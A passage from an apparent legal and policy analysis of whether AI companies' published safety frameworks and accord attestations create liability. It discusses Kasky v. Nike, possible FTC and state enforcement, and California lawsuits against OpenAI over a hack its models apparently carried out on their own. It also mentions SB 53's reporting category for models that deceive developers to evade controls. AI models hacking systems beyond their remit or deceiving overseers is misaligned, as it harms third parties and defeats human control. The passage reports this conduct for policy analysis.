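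The closest precedent for a pledge about corporate conduct is probably *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended the working conditions at its Asian suppliers, and Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued it for making false statements. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is misleading. The case settled the next year for $1.5 million, without a finding on whether the statements were false. While the case was pending, Nike withheld its corporate responsibility report. Liability for public statements can therefore lead companies to publish less, which is a real drawback in AI, where outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose. California voters later limited private lawsuits of this kind to people who had lost money or property, but public prosecutors can still bring them.

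A company can break a promise without deceiving anyone, for example if it sincerely meant to hire an auditor and failed. The risk of deception is greater if the company keeps displaying a promise it has stopped keeping, which is a good reason to revise a framework openly rather than quietly ignore it. The risk is greater still for attestations. If a signatory of the accord announces in January that it has hired an auditor when it hasn't, it has made a dated, false statement of fact.

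The accord might help a regulator here. According to its text, as quoted by webindia123, the four layers will give each company's customers confidence in the technology, so a developer could hardly argue that customers weren't supposed to rely on them. It is doubtful whether the FTC would bring such a case. Duball noticed that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC. However, Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force. State attorneys general can use their states' laws without the administration's approval.

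### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face hack

Two lawsuits against OpenAI may show how courts treat all this, though neither is a simple test of a broken promise.

One is a private class action over the hack, brought in San Francisco by a law firm and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to Duball, it alleges that the hack violated a California law against unauthorised computer access. It cites SB 53 more narrowly, to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that its models acted on their own. Private citizens can't sue for SB 53's penalties, which may be why the case relies on a hacking law.

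The other comes from the state of California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That allegation does not depend on OpenAI having published a framework or signed anything. A separate claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework would test SB 53. It is also unclear whether SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident like this attack. Most of the reportable categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, and it applies only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

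OpenAI's published commitments could still matter in a case about inadequate safeguards. American courts often let a jury see a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, although breaking them doesn't prove negligence by itself. A company whose framework describes the danger of models hacking other systems would also find it hard to claim that nobody foresaw it. For these reasons, some company lawyers will want the next version to be shorter. Anthropic's share prospectus already warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because nobody is sure which laws apply.
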